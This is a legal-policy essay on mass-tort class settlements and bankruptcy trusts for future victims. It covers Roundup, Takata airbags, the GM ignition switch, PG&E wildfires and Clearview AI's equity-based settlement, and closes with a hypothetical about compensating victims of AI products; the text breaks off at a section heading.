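*Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999) concerned a settlement of about $1.5 billion that claimants could not opt out of. Courts allow a compulsory class when a fund is too small to pay everyone, because anyone who opted out could take money from the rest. But Fibreboard and its insurers had negotiated the size of this fund. Fibreboard was worth about $235 million and would have contributed only $500,000 of its own money. The Supreme Court held that the parties cannot create a limited fund by agreeing on a number. They have to prove how much money is available, and the company should not keep nearly all its wealth.

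After these cases, a solvent company could not force future claimants into a class. It could still ask a court to approve a class that people were free to leave, if separate lawyers represented the healthy and the sick. The National Football League did this in a settlement over brain injuries, which a federal appeals court upheld in 2016. The settlement covered more than 20,000 retired players, many of them still healthy, for 65 years and with no cap on awards. But retired players know that they have been hit in the head, and the league can identify them.

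Roundup users are much harder to find. In June 2020, Bayer proposed a class for future claimants, together with a settlement of about $10 billion for many existing suits. It withdrew the class proposal that summer after a federal judge in California, Vince Chhabria, voiced doubts. In 2021 he refused to approve a revised version worth $2 billion. He objected in part that it would pay people for only four years, although lymphoma can take a decade or more to appear after exposure.

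### How the Roundup settlement works

Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018, has sold Roundup since 1974. It is uncertain whether the main ingredient, glyphosate, causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency called glyphosate "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, while the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency considers it unlikely to cause cancer when used as directed. People have made about 200,000 claims against Bayer, of which about 65,000 were outstanding in September 2026. Only about two dozen have reached a jury, with mixed results. One Georgia jury awarded $2.1 billion (Lieb, 2026, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer*).

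Bayer took its new class settlement to a state court in St. Louis, where many of the lawsuits were already pending. The federal class action rule that *Amchem* interpreted does not bind state courts, but Missouri's own rule is similar, and the constitutional right to due process applies in state courts too. In June 2026 a federal judge overruled objections and sent the settlement back to the St. Louis court, as Claims Journal's *Federal Judge Sends $7.25B Roundup Settlement Back to Missouri Court* (2026) reports.

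The class consists of U.S. residents exposed to Roundup before February 17, 2026, including both people who already have lymphoma and healthy people who may develop it. Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion over as many as 21 years. Stevenson (2026), in *Bayer Roundup settlement*, describes nine award tiers based on the claimant's age at diagnosis, how aggressive the cancer is, and whether exposure happened at work or at home.

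| | Average award | Range after adjustment (±20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed at work, aggressive cancer, diagnosed before 60 | $165,000 | $132,000 to $198,000 |
| Anyone diagnosed at 78 or older | $10,000 | $8,000 to $12,000 |
| Quick payment, home users only | | $6,000 to $14,500 |

An official called a special master adjusts each award within its range for the length of exposure, the quality of the evidence and the severity of the illness. Age matters much more than any of these. A landscaper diagnosed with an aggressive lymphoma at 58 gets an average of $165,000, and one diagnosed at 78 gets $10,000. A lower award for the older man makes some sense, though the drop is steep. He loses fewer years of life, and lymphoma becomes more common with age, so Roundup is less likely to have caused his.

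The standard of proof is low. Claimants don't have to prove that Roundup caused their cancer. They need medical records of the diagnosis, but they can generally establish exposure by attesting to at least 16 hours or 10 days of it over a lifetime. To count as exposed at work, a claimant must usually have spent more than 80 hours around Roundup on the job and earned a significant part of her income from that job.

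The administrator makes quick payments first, then pays standard awards by tier and in order of eligibility date. If the year's money runs out, the remaining claimants have to wait. People diagnosed in the future must wait an additional two years before their eligibility date, which is a long time for someone with an aggressive lymphoma. Anyone who is still healthy when the sixteenth yearly payment falls due leaves the settlement without any payment.

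It is hard to tell whether the money will last. Lawyers will receive $600 million, which leaves $6.65 billion at most. Suppose awards average $50,000. The 65,000 outstanding claims would use $3.25 billion, and the remaining $3.4 billion would pay for about 4,250 new claims a year over 16 years. Doctors diagnose roughly 80,000 Americans with non-Hodgkin lymphoma every year. Claimants do not have to show what caused their disease, so any of these patients who used enough Roundup before 2026 can claim. On these assumptions, the fund would fall short if more than about 5 percent of new patients qualified and filed. The fund may well be adequate, partly because older patients get much smaller awards and partly because many patients may never hear of the settlement and so never claim.

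### Choosing before a diagnosis

The settlement deals with the conflict in *Amchem* by giving the two groups different lawyers. Seeger, who also negotiated the talc deal, represents people who are already ill, and Eric Holland represents future claimants. That is a real improvement, but almost none of the people Holland represents chose him, and most have probably never heard of him.

The court gave preliminary approval on March 4, 2026 and authorized a notice campaign aimed at farmers, landscapers and others who might have used the product. Class members had until June 4 to opt out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bayer Wins Court Nod for $7.25 Billion Roundup Settlement* (2026). A healthy person had three months to choose between the settlement and the right to sue over an illness she would probably never get, since about one American in 50 develops non-Hodgkin lymphoma in their lifetime.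 A man who sprayed his driveway every summer would have had to notice the announcement, realize that it applied to him, and compare a possible award in 2038 with what a jury might give him that year. Hardly anyone would spend an afternoon on that, and ignoring the notice would not be irrational.

People who were already ill were in a different position, because many had lawyers and knew what their cases might be worth. The New Lede's *Bayer wins preliminary court approval for its proposed Roundup class action settlement* reports that lawyers for about 20,000 plaintiffs opposed the deal at that stage. Those plaintiffs could opt out and go on suing.

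One way to give healthy people a better choice is to let them make it after a diagnosis. BP's medical settlement over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill did roughly this by letting cleanup workers who became ill later sue for compensation, though not for punitive damages. Bayer would have paid much less for such a deal, because the people with the strongest cases would have left it. Those who stayed would probably have shared a smaller total.

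Gerson Smoger, a lawyer who objected to the agreement, called it "the scariest, worst future settlement that's ever been contemplated." He pointed out that it takes away future claimants' chance of punitive damages for decades while the product that exposed them stays on the market. Bayer has removed glyphosate from the Roundup it sells to home gardeners, but farmers still use the chemical. Punitive damages exist partly to make a company change what it sells, and Bayer has now capped most of its liability for past exposure. People first exposed after February 2026 can still sue, which preserves some of the pressure to change the product.

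A healthy user's silence is therefore poor evidence that she agreed to anything. In the Smallhold case, a Delaware bankruptcy judge refused to treat silence as consent to a release, but class actions for damages routinely treat it that way. The Roundup settlement is better described as a decision that a judge and an appointed lawyer made for her. Its fairness then depends on whether the terms are good. A later ruling made them look considerably better, but it came too late for anyone to consider when deciding whether to opt out.

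### The Supreme Court ruling and the approval

Most Roundup suits argued that Monsanto should have warned users about cancer. Later in June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 in *Monsanto v. Durnell* that federal pesticide law bars such claims under state law, because the federal government does not require a cancer warning on the label and states may not add their own requirements. People who had opted out to pursue a bigger award lost their main argument. They can still allege defective design, negligence or fraud, but a Missouri jury rejected all three claims in October, in the first Roundup verdict after the ruling.

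After the ruling, a settlement that had looked small in March looked better than the likely alternative. But the ruling did not settle whether the class was proper. Goldfarb argues in *What Durnell Ruling Means For Mo. Roundup Settlement* that it did not address whether the lawyers had assembled the class merely to contain Monsanto's liability.

Judge Timothy Boyer approved the settlement on November 20, 2026. Objectors had complained that the awards were small compared with those in earlier Roundup settlements. Boyer answered that further delay could leave seriously ill people waiting "an indeterminate number of years," and he called the average payments "fair and adequate." He also saw a risk that Bayer would file for bankruptcy if he rejected the deal.

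That risk deserves less weight than the others, because *Durnell* had just removed much of Bayer's liability and the Third Circuit's test requires a company to show real financial distress. Bayer could still have looked for a more lenient court, as Johnson & Johnson did, and even a failed bankruptcy filing could have frozen the lawsuits for years. But if courts approve a settlement because the company might otherwise go bankrupt, solvent companies have a reason to keep bankruptcy possible while they negotiate.

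Martin (2026) noted in *Roundup Settlement Gains Court Approval* that objectors could still appeal as of the start of December. Missouri's rules generally give them until about the end of the month. Claimants can apply in the meantime, but the administrator cannot pay anyone until the judgment takes effect. Bayer says it will stop paying into the fund while any appeal is pending.

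## Takata airbags and General Motors ignition switches: people injured after the bankruptcy

The Roundup settlement covers people who had used the weedkiller before February 2026, even if they were still healthy. Other products hurt people who first encountered them long after the seller went bankrupt. A teenager who buys a third-hand Honda this year could lose an eye to an airbag whose maker filed for bankruptcy when he was in elementary school.

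A person is entitled to share in a bankrupt company's money only if they have a claim, which the Bankruptcy Code defines as a right to payment, including one that is contingent, disputed or not yet due. A claim helps its holder if someone has set aside money to pay it. But a court can also cancel claims, or stop people from bringing them against whoever buys the business. Someone with a claim and no fund to pay it can therefore be worse off than someone with no claim, who may still be able to sue the buyer.

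### The Takata trust

Takata, a Japanese company that supplied airbags to most large carmakers, used ammonium nitrate to inflate them. After years of heat and humidity, the chemical can burn too violently and burst its metal casing, which sends fragments into the driver's face and neck. Takata filed for bankruptcy in June 2017. In February 2018 the Delaware bankruptcy court approved a plan for Takata's American subsidiary that created a trust to compensate for injuries and deaths, according to Motley Rice.

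Takata's bankruptcy plan could not rely on section 524(g), which covers only asbestos, but it still provides for future victims. *If You Were Injured by a Malfunctioning Takata Airbag* (Green, 2022) put the trust's size at about $140 million and invited claims from people who "have suffered or will suffer" injury. Green, the professor who runs the trust, also runs a separate $125 million restitution fund, which came from Takata's guilty plea to fraud in 2017.

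Under the same plea, carmakers got $850 million for their recall costs, according to the Justice Department. That is nearly seven times what injured people got, because Takata pleaded guilty to defrauding the carmakers. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Claimant’s Motion for Reconsideration* explains that the drivers were not legally victims of that crime. They received a share only because the plea agreement included them.

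The restitution fund scores each injury in points and then decides what a point is worth. In the first round, in 2019, a point was worth $64.34, and 102 people received between $643.40 and $608,013, as FenderBender's *Takata Victims to Receive $9.8M in First Round of Payouts* (2019) reported. The average was about $96,000. The point value works like a payment percentage, since Green can start low and pay more later. In May 2021 the two funds together paid another $46 million to 161 people they had already paid, or about $286,000 each. The Takata Special Master's *Takata Airbag Funds announce $46,000,000 in Supplemental Victim Payments* (2021) attributes the increase to new money and a lower forecast of future claims. Green added that the funds still could not compensate victims fully. His caution avoided the Manville Trust's mistake of paying too much at the start, but it meant that badly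 injured people had to wait for a large part of their money.

Green has an advantage that no asbestos trustee had, because each bad inflator a mechanic takes out of a car removes a possible future claim. Carmakers have repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million inflators, according to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Green still expected hundreds more claims in 2021, because many owners had ignored the recall and the inflators become more dangerous with age. Under an order in *United States of America v. Takata Corporation*, any money left in the restitution fund goes to the federal government five years after the plea or when the recall is complete, whichever comes later, though Green can ask for more time. Drivers hurt after that will depend on the trust for compensation.

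Claims that an airbag stayed in one piece but opened too hard are much harder to prove. The claimant must show that the airbag opened late, that the inflator built up too much pressure, and that contact with the opening airbag made the injuries worse. Mary Lyon Wolfe died 17 days after crashing a 2002 Honda Accord in February 2008. Her estate could not apply to the restitution fund until ten years after the crash. It asked for 5,000 points, worth about $322,000 at the 2019 rate, and sent photographs of the scene, the car's interior and similar inflators. Green and an independent reviewer both rejected the claim, mainly because no evidence showed that the airbag had opened late, and the court upheld the decision.

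Honda, which was not bankrupt, also joined the plan and was protected by a channeling injunction. People injured in its cars must first go through a claims process in which, Motley Rice says, Honda pays the full value of the injury. A court might not approve this part of the plan today. Since the Purdue ruling, a release for a company that is not bankrupt needs the consent of the people it binds, and people who have not been hurt yet cannot give it.

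### When a claim arises

Takata's plan could offer money to future victims even if they had no claims. Whether such victims have claims matters when existing creditors object to sharing the money, or when a buyer wants to block a later lawsuit.

Under the conduct test, a claim arises when the company does what makes it liable, such as selling a dangerous product. *Jeld-Wen, Inc. v. Van Brunt (In Re Grossman's Inc.)* (Sloviter, 2010) gives the example of a woman injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. She had the device before its maker filed for bankruptcy, and in 1988 a federal appeals court held that her claim dated from the maker's conduct, not from when the harm appeared. That court did not decide whether the bankruptcy could cancel the claim.

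Taken literally, the conduct test also gives claims to people who have never been near the product. This became a problem in the bankruptcy of Piper Aircraft, which had made light planes since 1937. When Piper filed in 1991, 50,000 to 60,000 of its planes were still in use in the United States, and it had no liability insurance for accidents after 1987. Pilatus, a prospective buyer, wanted the court to appoint a representative who would arrange to set money aside for people hurt in later crashes. This would also help Pilatus, because victims who could be paid from a fund would have less reason to sue the buyer. The representative, David Epstein, filed a claim for about $100 million. Piper's existing creditors objected because they would have had to share with these people.

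The Eleventh Circuit rejected Epstein's claim in *In re Piper Aircraft, Corp* (Black, 1995). Black wrote that his approach would let anyone hold a claim because they might one day encounter a Piper plane. Under her relationship test, a person has a claim only if they had some connection to the product, such as contact, exposure or a purchase, before the court confirmed the plan. The person must also be identifiable, at least as a member of a group, and the company's liability must come from what it did before it filed for bankruptcy.

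Piper's 1995 bankruptcy plan still created a trust for future crash victims. The plan sold the business and sent later claims over planes Piper had built to the trust instead of the buyer, according to Lerner's *Piper Aircraft Bankruptcy Court Gives Parties ‘Crash’ Course in Parameters of Channeling*. The trust ran for twenty years without the court having to step in.

*Protecting Future Product Liability Claimants*, a 1999 article by finance professors who advised on a similar trust, explains how an unnamed aircraft maker funded that trust. The trust received cash, shares, options and bonds that ranked ahead of the company's other debt. After seven years, actuaries would recalculate what future victims would need, and the company would issue another bond to cover any shortfall. The actuaries could use a steady accident record, with between 433 and 591 fatal private plane accidents a year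 from 1982 to 1994, and a 1994 law generally ended a maker's liability once a plane was 18 years old. But a few years later, investors would not lend the company money for new models unless the trust gave up its bonds' priority. The professors advised the trust to accept, because a company that could not develop new planes might eventually default on the bonds.

The third test comes from Grossman's, a home improvement chain that went through bankruptcy in 1997. Its advertisements of the deadline for claims didn't mention asbestos, although the company knew it had sold products containing asbestos. Mary Van Brunt had bought building materials there in 1977, and she developed mesothelioma in 2006. Under the Third Circuit's old rule, a claim arose only when a person gained the right to sue under state law. In New York, Van Brunt gained that right when she became ill, so the 1997 plan would not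 have cancelled her claim. But no other appeals court had followed that rule, and the Third Circuit abandoned it. The court held that a claim arises when a person is exposed to the product or conduct that later injures them, which for Van Brunt was in 1977.

Her claim might still survive. Sloviter wrote that a bankruptcy cannot cancel the claim of someone who had inadequate notice of the bankruptcy, and sent the case back to the lower court. A law review comment, *Treading Murky Waters*, argues that the decision left the law on such claims unclear. *Third Circuit Extends Grossman’s “Claims” Test To Post-Petition, Pre-Confirmation Exposures* (Alberto 2012) reports that in 2012 the Third Circuit extended the exposure test to people exposed after the filing but before the court confirms the plan. This brings the exposure test close to the Piper test.

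### The General Motors sale

General Motors lost more than $70 billion in a year and a half and filed for bankruptcy on June 1, 2009. It sold its business under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets a bankrupt company sell property "free and clear" of other people's interests in it, rather than through an ordinary Chapter 11 plan, which could have taken years. A new company, mostly owned by the U.S. Treasury, bought the business in a process that took forty days. The old company kept most of the debts and was left to liquidate.

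Outside bankruptcy, a company that buys another's assets usually does not take on its debts. Most states make exceptions, known as successor liability, if the buyer agreed to take on the debts, if the sale defrauded creditors, or if the buyer is really the same business under a new owner. New GM was an obvious target for such claims because it kept making the same brands of car, and it relied on the sale order for protection.

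People hurt in crashes after the sale fared well because New GM agreed to be liable for accidents in the old company's cars. It also took on warranties and, after state attorneys general objected, claims under "lemon laws," which protect people whose new cars cannot be fixed. The law did not require New GM to accept any of these liabilities, but it would have struggled to attract new customers if it had abandoned existing ones.

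New GM did not take on other claims over the ignition switch. In millions of the old company's cars, a stray knee or a heavy keychain could turn off the switch, shutting down the engine and disabling the airbags. The company approved the switch in 2002, although it had never passed testing and an engineer had called it "the switch from hell." In 2006 engineers strengthened it without changing the part number, which concealed the change. By May 2009, just before the bankruptcy, staff had identified the switch as one of the two most likely reasons airbags were failing to open.

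New GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 2.6 million (Dye, 2016, *GM not protected from ignition switch claims*). Mealey's (2016) linked the switch to at least 124 deaths and 275 injuries. New GM tried to use the sale order to block suits over crashes before the sale and over an estimated $7 billion to $10 billion in other losses to owners. The Second Circuit ruled against New GM for every group below in *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2016).

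| Who was suing | Did the sale order cover their claims? | Why New GM could not block them |
|---|---|---|
| People hurt in crashes before the sale | Yes | They had not received proper notice |
| Owners who lost money because of the switch | Yes | They had not received proper notice |
| People who bought the cars used after the sale | No | They had no earlier connection with the old company |
| People suing over what New GM itself did | No | Their claims arose after the bankruptcy filing |

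The old company had advertised the sale in newspapers, which is enough notice for claimants a company does not know about. But it knew about the defective switch, or should have, and federal law required it to keep the name and address of each car's first owner, so it had to write to them. The bankruptcy court thought letters would have made no difference, because it had already rejected the same legal objections from other people. The Second Circuit disagreed because the sale was negotiated, and owners with billions of dollars in claims might have won concessions, as the attorneys general did, especially when each day of delay would have cost the company more than $125 million.

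For used-car buyers, the court returned to an example from one of its older cases, in which a company has built 10,000 bridges and can predict that one will fail. The court had warned that if everyone who might be on that bridge already had a claim, there would be "enormous practical and perhaps constitutional problems," since nobody knows who they are. Similarly, nobody in 2009 could have known who would buy a used Chevrolet in 2012.

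General Motors (2017) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that a buyer acting in good faith should not lose its protection because the seller failed to give notice. The Court declined. If buyers fear hidden claims, they will offer less, and the seller's creditors will have less to share. But the argument for protecting the buyer would be stronger for an unrelated company, because New GM had inherited the old company's business and much of its knowledge. ABI, the American Bankruptcy Institute, noted that it was unclear whether the ruling would apply to an unrelated buyer, and that the lower court had not decided whether New GM was liable as a successor.

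Late notice also cost these claimants a share of the old company's money. By March 2014, the trust for its creditors had distributed about 90 percent of its New GM securities. The sale agreement required New GM to add 10 million shares if the court estimated that creditors' claims exceeded $35 billion. The expected total was about $32 billion, but it would have exceeded $35 billion if the court had counted the owners' losses at even half of the lower estimate.

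### A model sold in bankruptcy

Suppose a developer releases an AI model in 2026 and files for bankruptcy in 2027. Another company buys the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, free and clear of old claims. A pharmacy chain uses the model to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations. In 2028 the model misses one, and a new customer suffers kidney failure. She has never used the model or heard of the developer. The same thing happens to a man whose prescriptions the model has checked since 2026.

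| Test | The new customer | The long-standing customer |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Has a claim in the bankruptcy | Has a claim |
| Exposure (Grossman's) | No claim | Probably has a claim |
| Relationship (Piper) | No claim | Probably has a claim, if the pharmacy's records identify him |

Under the conduct test, the woman has a claim because the developer built and sold the model before it filed for bankruptcy. But the bar date passed before she was injured, so she gets nothing unless the plan set up a trust. The buyer will also argue that the sale order covers her. She can answer that she had no notice, but the General Motors ruling gives her limited help because General Motors had its customers' addresses, while the developer has only the pharmacy chain's address and not those of the chain's patients. A newspaper notice is usually enough for people a company cannot identify. To reject her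 argument, a court would still have to accept that an advertisement in 2027 gave fair warning to someone with no connection to the model until 2028, and the reasoning in the bridge example suggests that it would refuse.

Under the other two tests she has no claim, so she has no right to a share of the developer's money, but the sale order does not stop her from suing the buyer. This may not help her much, because to hold the buyer liable as a successor she would probably have to show that it was carrying on the developer's business. New GM took over nearly a whole company, while a rival that buys only the weights, without the staff, brand or customers, looks much less like a continuation of that business.

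She has a better chance if she can sue the buyer over its own conduct, and that depends on how the pharmacy gets the model. If the buyer runs the model on its own computers and sells access, the buyer supplied the answer that injured her. The sale order would not protect it, just as New GM's did not protect New GM from claims over its own conduct. Two suits against the buyer of Piper's business are also encouraging for her, because the bankruptcy court let them go ahead. In one, crash victims' families accused the buyer of failing to warn about a defect that it allegedly discovered after the sale. In the other, the plaintiffs claimed it had waited too long to update a pilot's handbook. A company that keeps selling access to a model after learning that it misses drug interactions would be in a similar position.

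If the pharmacy runs a copy it downloaded in 2026, the buyer may not know the copy exists. The woman can sue the pharmacy, but the developer no longer exists and the buyer has done nothing to her. Only a trust for later victims would pay her for the developer's part in the injury.

The Takata and Piper plans show that a court doesn't need a special statute to approve a trust for people injured after a bankruptcy. But a prospective buyer of Piper had asked for money to be set aside for future victims, and a company that wants only an AI developer's model weights would have less reason to ask because it has less to fear from lawsuits. Existing creditors would object, as Piper's did, and they would have a stronger argument that future claims are hard to estimate, because Piper's actuaries had years of crashes to count, while a court in 2027 would have about one year of reports on the model.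 *Protecting Future Product Liability Claimants* predicted that a judge would be more likely to require this kind of trust from a cigarette company than from a software company.

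## Victims paid in company shares: Pacific Gas and Electric and Clearview AI

A trust can pay victims only out of what the company gives it, and a company short of cash may have little to give except its own shares. Issuing new shares takes no cash. The existing owners bear the cost, because each old share becomes a smaller part of the company. The victims end up with an investment they did not choose. They may collect far more than the company could have paid at the time of the settlement if it recovers, but they will probably get nothing if it fails, because shareholders come after creditors.

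### The Fire Victim Trust

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies power to much of northern and central California. It filed for Chapter 11 in January 2019, facing claims over wildfires in 2015, 2017 and 2018. The worst of them, the Camp Fire of 2018, killed 85 people and destroyed the town of Paradise.

PG&E agreed to pay more than $25 billion for wildfire losses, and ABI notes that insurers and California governments received their settlements entirely in cash. People who had lost homes or relatives got a trust nominally worth $13.5 billion, half in cash and half in PG&E shares. The trust received about 478 million shares, nearly a quarter of the company, which had to sell for about $14 each to raise the promised $6.75 billion. In the summer of 2021, a year after the trust opened, they were trading near $10, according to United Policyholders' *After years of deadly fires, PG&E again vows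 to do better*. That left the trust about $2 billion short.

The first trustee, John Trotter, could sell the shares at a loss or keep billions of dollars in a company whose stock might fall after another fire. He waited, and the price did not recover much until 2022, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Fire Victim Trust to issue new round of payments*. The trust sold 410 million shares in eight sales, then sold the last 67.7 million in December 2023 for $1.2 billion, or about $17.70 a share.

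Each $1 increase in the share price added $478 million to the value of the trust's shares. The table shows how much of the $19.57 billion in approved claims the original fund could have covered if the trust had sold all its shares at a single price. It leaves out running costs and money from other sources.

| Share price | Value of the shares | Shares plus $6.75 billion in cash | Share of approved claims |
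|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (mid-2021) | $4.8 billion | $11.5 billion | 59% |
| $14.13 (as promised) | $6.75 billion | $13.5 billion | 69% |
| $17.70 (final sale) | $8.5 billion | $15.2 billion | 78% |

The Fire Victim Trust raised its payment percentage as it sold shares and settled more claims, and it made its last distribution in October 2026. The right-hand column is for a family with an approved claim of $300,000, close to the average of $294,000.

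| Announced | Total paid so far | On a $300,000 claim |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 30% | $90,000 |
| January 2023 | 60% | $180,000 |
| March 2024 | 66% | $198,000 |
| September 2024 | 70% | $210,000 |
| September 2026 | 71.25% | $213,750 |

(The trustee also raised the rate in February 2022.) The last increase came from a settlement with a tree-trimming company, one of several businesses and people the trust had pursued over the fires. By the end of October 2026, the trust had paid $13.96 billion to about 66,000 claimants.

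This is a much better result than most mass tort trusts achieve. The shares were not the main reason it fell short of full payment, because even $13.5 billion in cash would have covered only 69 percent of the claims. Some lawyers had encouraged victims to expect full payment, but Cathy Yanni, who succeeded Trotter, said that this "was never true."

The shares delayed payments to victims. A family that needed to rebuild in 2021 had at most 30 percent of its money, and usually less. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that by mid-April the trust had made only 183 payments at the 30 percent rate, along with 7,364 smaller preliminary payments. Some of that delay came from reviewing claims, since half the fund was never in shares. But Trotter could not safely pay out 60 percent while a bad fire season might halve the value of the trust's shares. The families had no say in his gamble, which succeeded.

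### Clearview's 23 percent

Clearview AI sells a search engine for faces. It copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and uses AI to turn each face into a set of measurements. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back other pictures of that person, with links to where they appeared. The database held about three billion images when *The New York Times* described it in January 2020, and 50 billion by 2024.

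People whose photographs were in Clearview's database sued in several states, and a court in Chicago took charge of the federal cases. The strongest claims came from Illinois, where a 2008 law covers biometric data, such as fingerprints and face measurements. A person can collect $1,000 from a company that broke the law carelessly, or $5,000 if it did so recklessly or on purpose. At $1,000 each, 225,000 Illinois residents, less than 2 percent of the state's population, could have won $225 million, about as much as the company was worth.

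Clearview was a start-up funded by investors and government contracts. Settlement talks in 2022 failed because the plaintiffs wanted a large cash payment. Wayne Andersen, the retired judge who mediated, was convinced that Clearview could not pay even tens of millions of dollars. Some of its lenders also had a security interest in its technology, so in a bankruptcy they would have been paid first. When talks resumed in 2023, both sides accepted that the class would have to take a stake in the company. They argued for months over its size, because too large a stake would have deterred the new investors Clearview needed to survive.

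They agreed on 23 percent. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman, in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, approved the deal on March 20, 2025. The class would not receive actual shares or votes. It would have a right to money, which a court-appointed settlement master could collect in one of four ways:

- Clearview sells shares to the public for the first time.
- Another company buys Clearview or merges with it.
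- The settlement master sells the class's right to an outside investor.
- The settlement master demands cash equal to 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the approval. He must do this by September 30, 2027.

Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the settlement. They said nobody knew what Clearview was worth or whether the class would ever receive anything, and they thought the lawyers' 39.1 percent fee was too high. Above all, they said the deal did nothing to stop Clearview from using people's faces. Coleman answered that only the Illinois law gave a strong basis for ordering Clearview to stop. Clearview had also agreed in a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union to stop selling to most private customers.

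### What the stake could be worth

The class's lawyers valued Clearview at about $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth $51.75 million. The claims administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims. The table shows the average payment after legal fees but doesn't account for smaller costs or any new shares.

| Value of Clearview | 23% stake | After legal fees | Average, 65,000 claims | Average, 125,000 claims |
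|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $11.5 million | $7 million | $108 | $56 |
| $225 million | $51.75 million | $31.5 million | $485 | $252 |
| $500 million | $115 million | $70 million | $1,077 | $560 |
| $1 billion | $230 million | $140 million | $2,155 | $1,121 |

Few people would get the average, because the payout depends on where a claimant lives. Claimants from Illinois would get ten shares of the fund each, those from California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. Suppose 100,000 people claim, of whom 30,000 are from Illinois, 30,000 from the other three states and 40,000 from elsewhere. At the $225 million valuation, an Illinois resident would get about $640, a Californian $320 and a Texan $64.

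These sums look reasonable only because so few people filed claims. The class included almost anyone in the United States whose face had appeared online. If 200 million people had filed, the average payment would have been about 16 cents.

The stake could also shrink before it paid anything. Start-ups raise money by issuing new shares, which would dilute the class's stake along with the founders'. *Injury Equity* (Schaack 2025), the fullest study of such deals, points out that new investors often demand preferred stock, which pays them before the founders. If new investors were entitled to the first $100 million and Clearview then sold for $225 million, the class would get at most 23 percent of the remaining $125 million, or $28.75 million.

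The cash option was meant to guarantee that the class got something, but it was probably worth much less than the stake. For 17 percent of revenue to match the stake's $51.75 million value, Clearview would have to take in about $304 million over two and a half years, or $120 million a year. Investors would be unlikely to value a growing software company with that much revenue at only $225 million. If Clearview's revenue were $20 million a year, the option would bring in about $8.6 million, or roughly $52 for each of 100,000 claimants after fees.

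### The appeal

Two class members from outside the four favored states appealed, with support from 24 states and the District of Columbia. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports the states' argument that Clearview should at least have to let people nationwide opt out of its database.

The Seventh Circuit threw out the approval on July 13, 2026. Judge David Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, did not object to paying victims with a stake in the company. The stake's value was uncertain, but the alternative was a serious risk of bankruptcy, in which the class might have received "cents on the dollar or perhaps nothing at all." He also accepted that the settlement included no order restraining Clearview, because the claims that might have supported a nationwide order were weak.

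The problem was the split of ten, five and one shares. Everyone who approved it on behalf of the class came from one of the four states that did better, and no lawyer represented only the people who got a single share. Hamilton thought the ranking of the claims might well be right. But as in *Amchem*, the court could not tell whether the terms were fair to a group with nobody bargaining for it. None of the eight original class representatives had agreed to the deal, and the lead lawyers had replaced them all, which Hamilton also saw as a possible warning sign.

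The case went back to Coleman, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026. If the parties reach a similar deal, she will have to examine Clearview's revenue herself and make findings about the cash option, which she did not do the first time. The original deadline for using that option is less than ten months away.

### Owning part of the company that hurt you

The two deals gave victims different interests. Fires cost PG&E money, so its victims could want both safer power lines and a higher share price. Similarly, the Manville Trust's shares gained value from a business that no longer depended on asbestos. But Clearview makes its money from the searches that the class sued over. Its victims would collect more if more police departments searched for their faces, and an order protecting their privacy could wipe out their payment. The conflict is practical as well as moral.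 *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's argument that an order to delete data in Britain could end its business.

One member of the class told Coleman, "I don't care if Clearview goes bankrupt." For her, a share of the profits was no substitute for stopping the conduct. Schaack takes this objection seriously but also sees an advantage in tying payment to the company's growth. Each new customer may invade the same people's privacy again, so a payment that grows with the company also grows with the harm, unlike a fixed sum. This is a fair point about the total payment, but it works less well for individuals, because a woman whose face police search for fifty times gets no more than a neighbor whose face they never search for.

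Schaack also argues that lawyers have little reason to sue start-ups that have no cash, however badly they behave, and that the prospect of a stake in the company gives lawyers a reason. If investors knew they could lose 23 percent of a company this way, they might ask harder questions before funding it. But founders may care less about losing shares years later than about paying a bill now.

Another problem is that when a harm is costly to the company, its shares lose value just as the trust needs more money. Suppose a trust holds $500 million in cash and $500 million in shares, and expects $2 billion in claims, so it can pay 50 percent of each claim. Then researchers find that the product has injured more people than expected. Expected claims rise to $3 billion, and the shares fall by 40 percent because investors expect more lawsuits. The trust now has $800 million and can pay about 27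 percent. If it had held only cash, it could still have paid about 33 percent. The risk is greatest when the share price depends on hopes of future growth, as it does for today's AI developers.

PG&E's victims were partly protected from the risk of claims rising while the shares fell. The Fire Victim Trust's *Basic Information* limits claims to listed fires and requires them to have been filed by the end of 2019. A later fire could therefore lower the share price but could not add claimants to the trust. In a second bankruptcy, however, victims of a later fire would have ranked ahead of the earlier victims, because they would have been PG&E's creditors while the trust was only a shareholder. A trust for a slow-developing disease, which has to keep paying people for decades, would face both higher claims and a lower share price.

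The simplest protection is to sell the shares early, as asbestos trusts generally do, though a trust that owns a quarter of a company may push down the share price by selling. Schaack proposes that courts presume against these deals unless the alternatives are worse, and that they require limits on the company's conduct and stronger protection against dilution. She would also let class members who don't want a stake in the company sell their shares to other members, an idea Hamilton called "intriguing."

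A company can also guarantee the price of the shares it pays out. In a 1989 settlement over TSO Financial's stock, the company promised to make up the difference if its shares did not trade at $12 or more for ten days in a row within four years. Clearview could not have afforded such a promise. PG&E was better able to make one, since it was also paying insurers and governments in cash. A guarantee of $14 a share would have cost it about $2 billion at mid-2021 prices and much less after the share price recovered. Its other shareholders would have carried the risk instead of people who had lost their homes.

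## Which AI harms a trust could pay for

A trust can pay only for harms that its staff can verify and value, whether it holds cash or a company's shares. Some AI harms are much easier to assess than others. An author whose novel appears on a list of pirated books has to prove almost nothing else. A man who wired money to a scammer using a cloned voice may never learn whose software produced the voice.

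### The claims now in court

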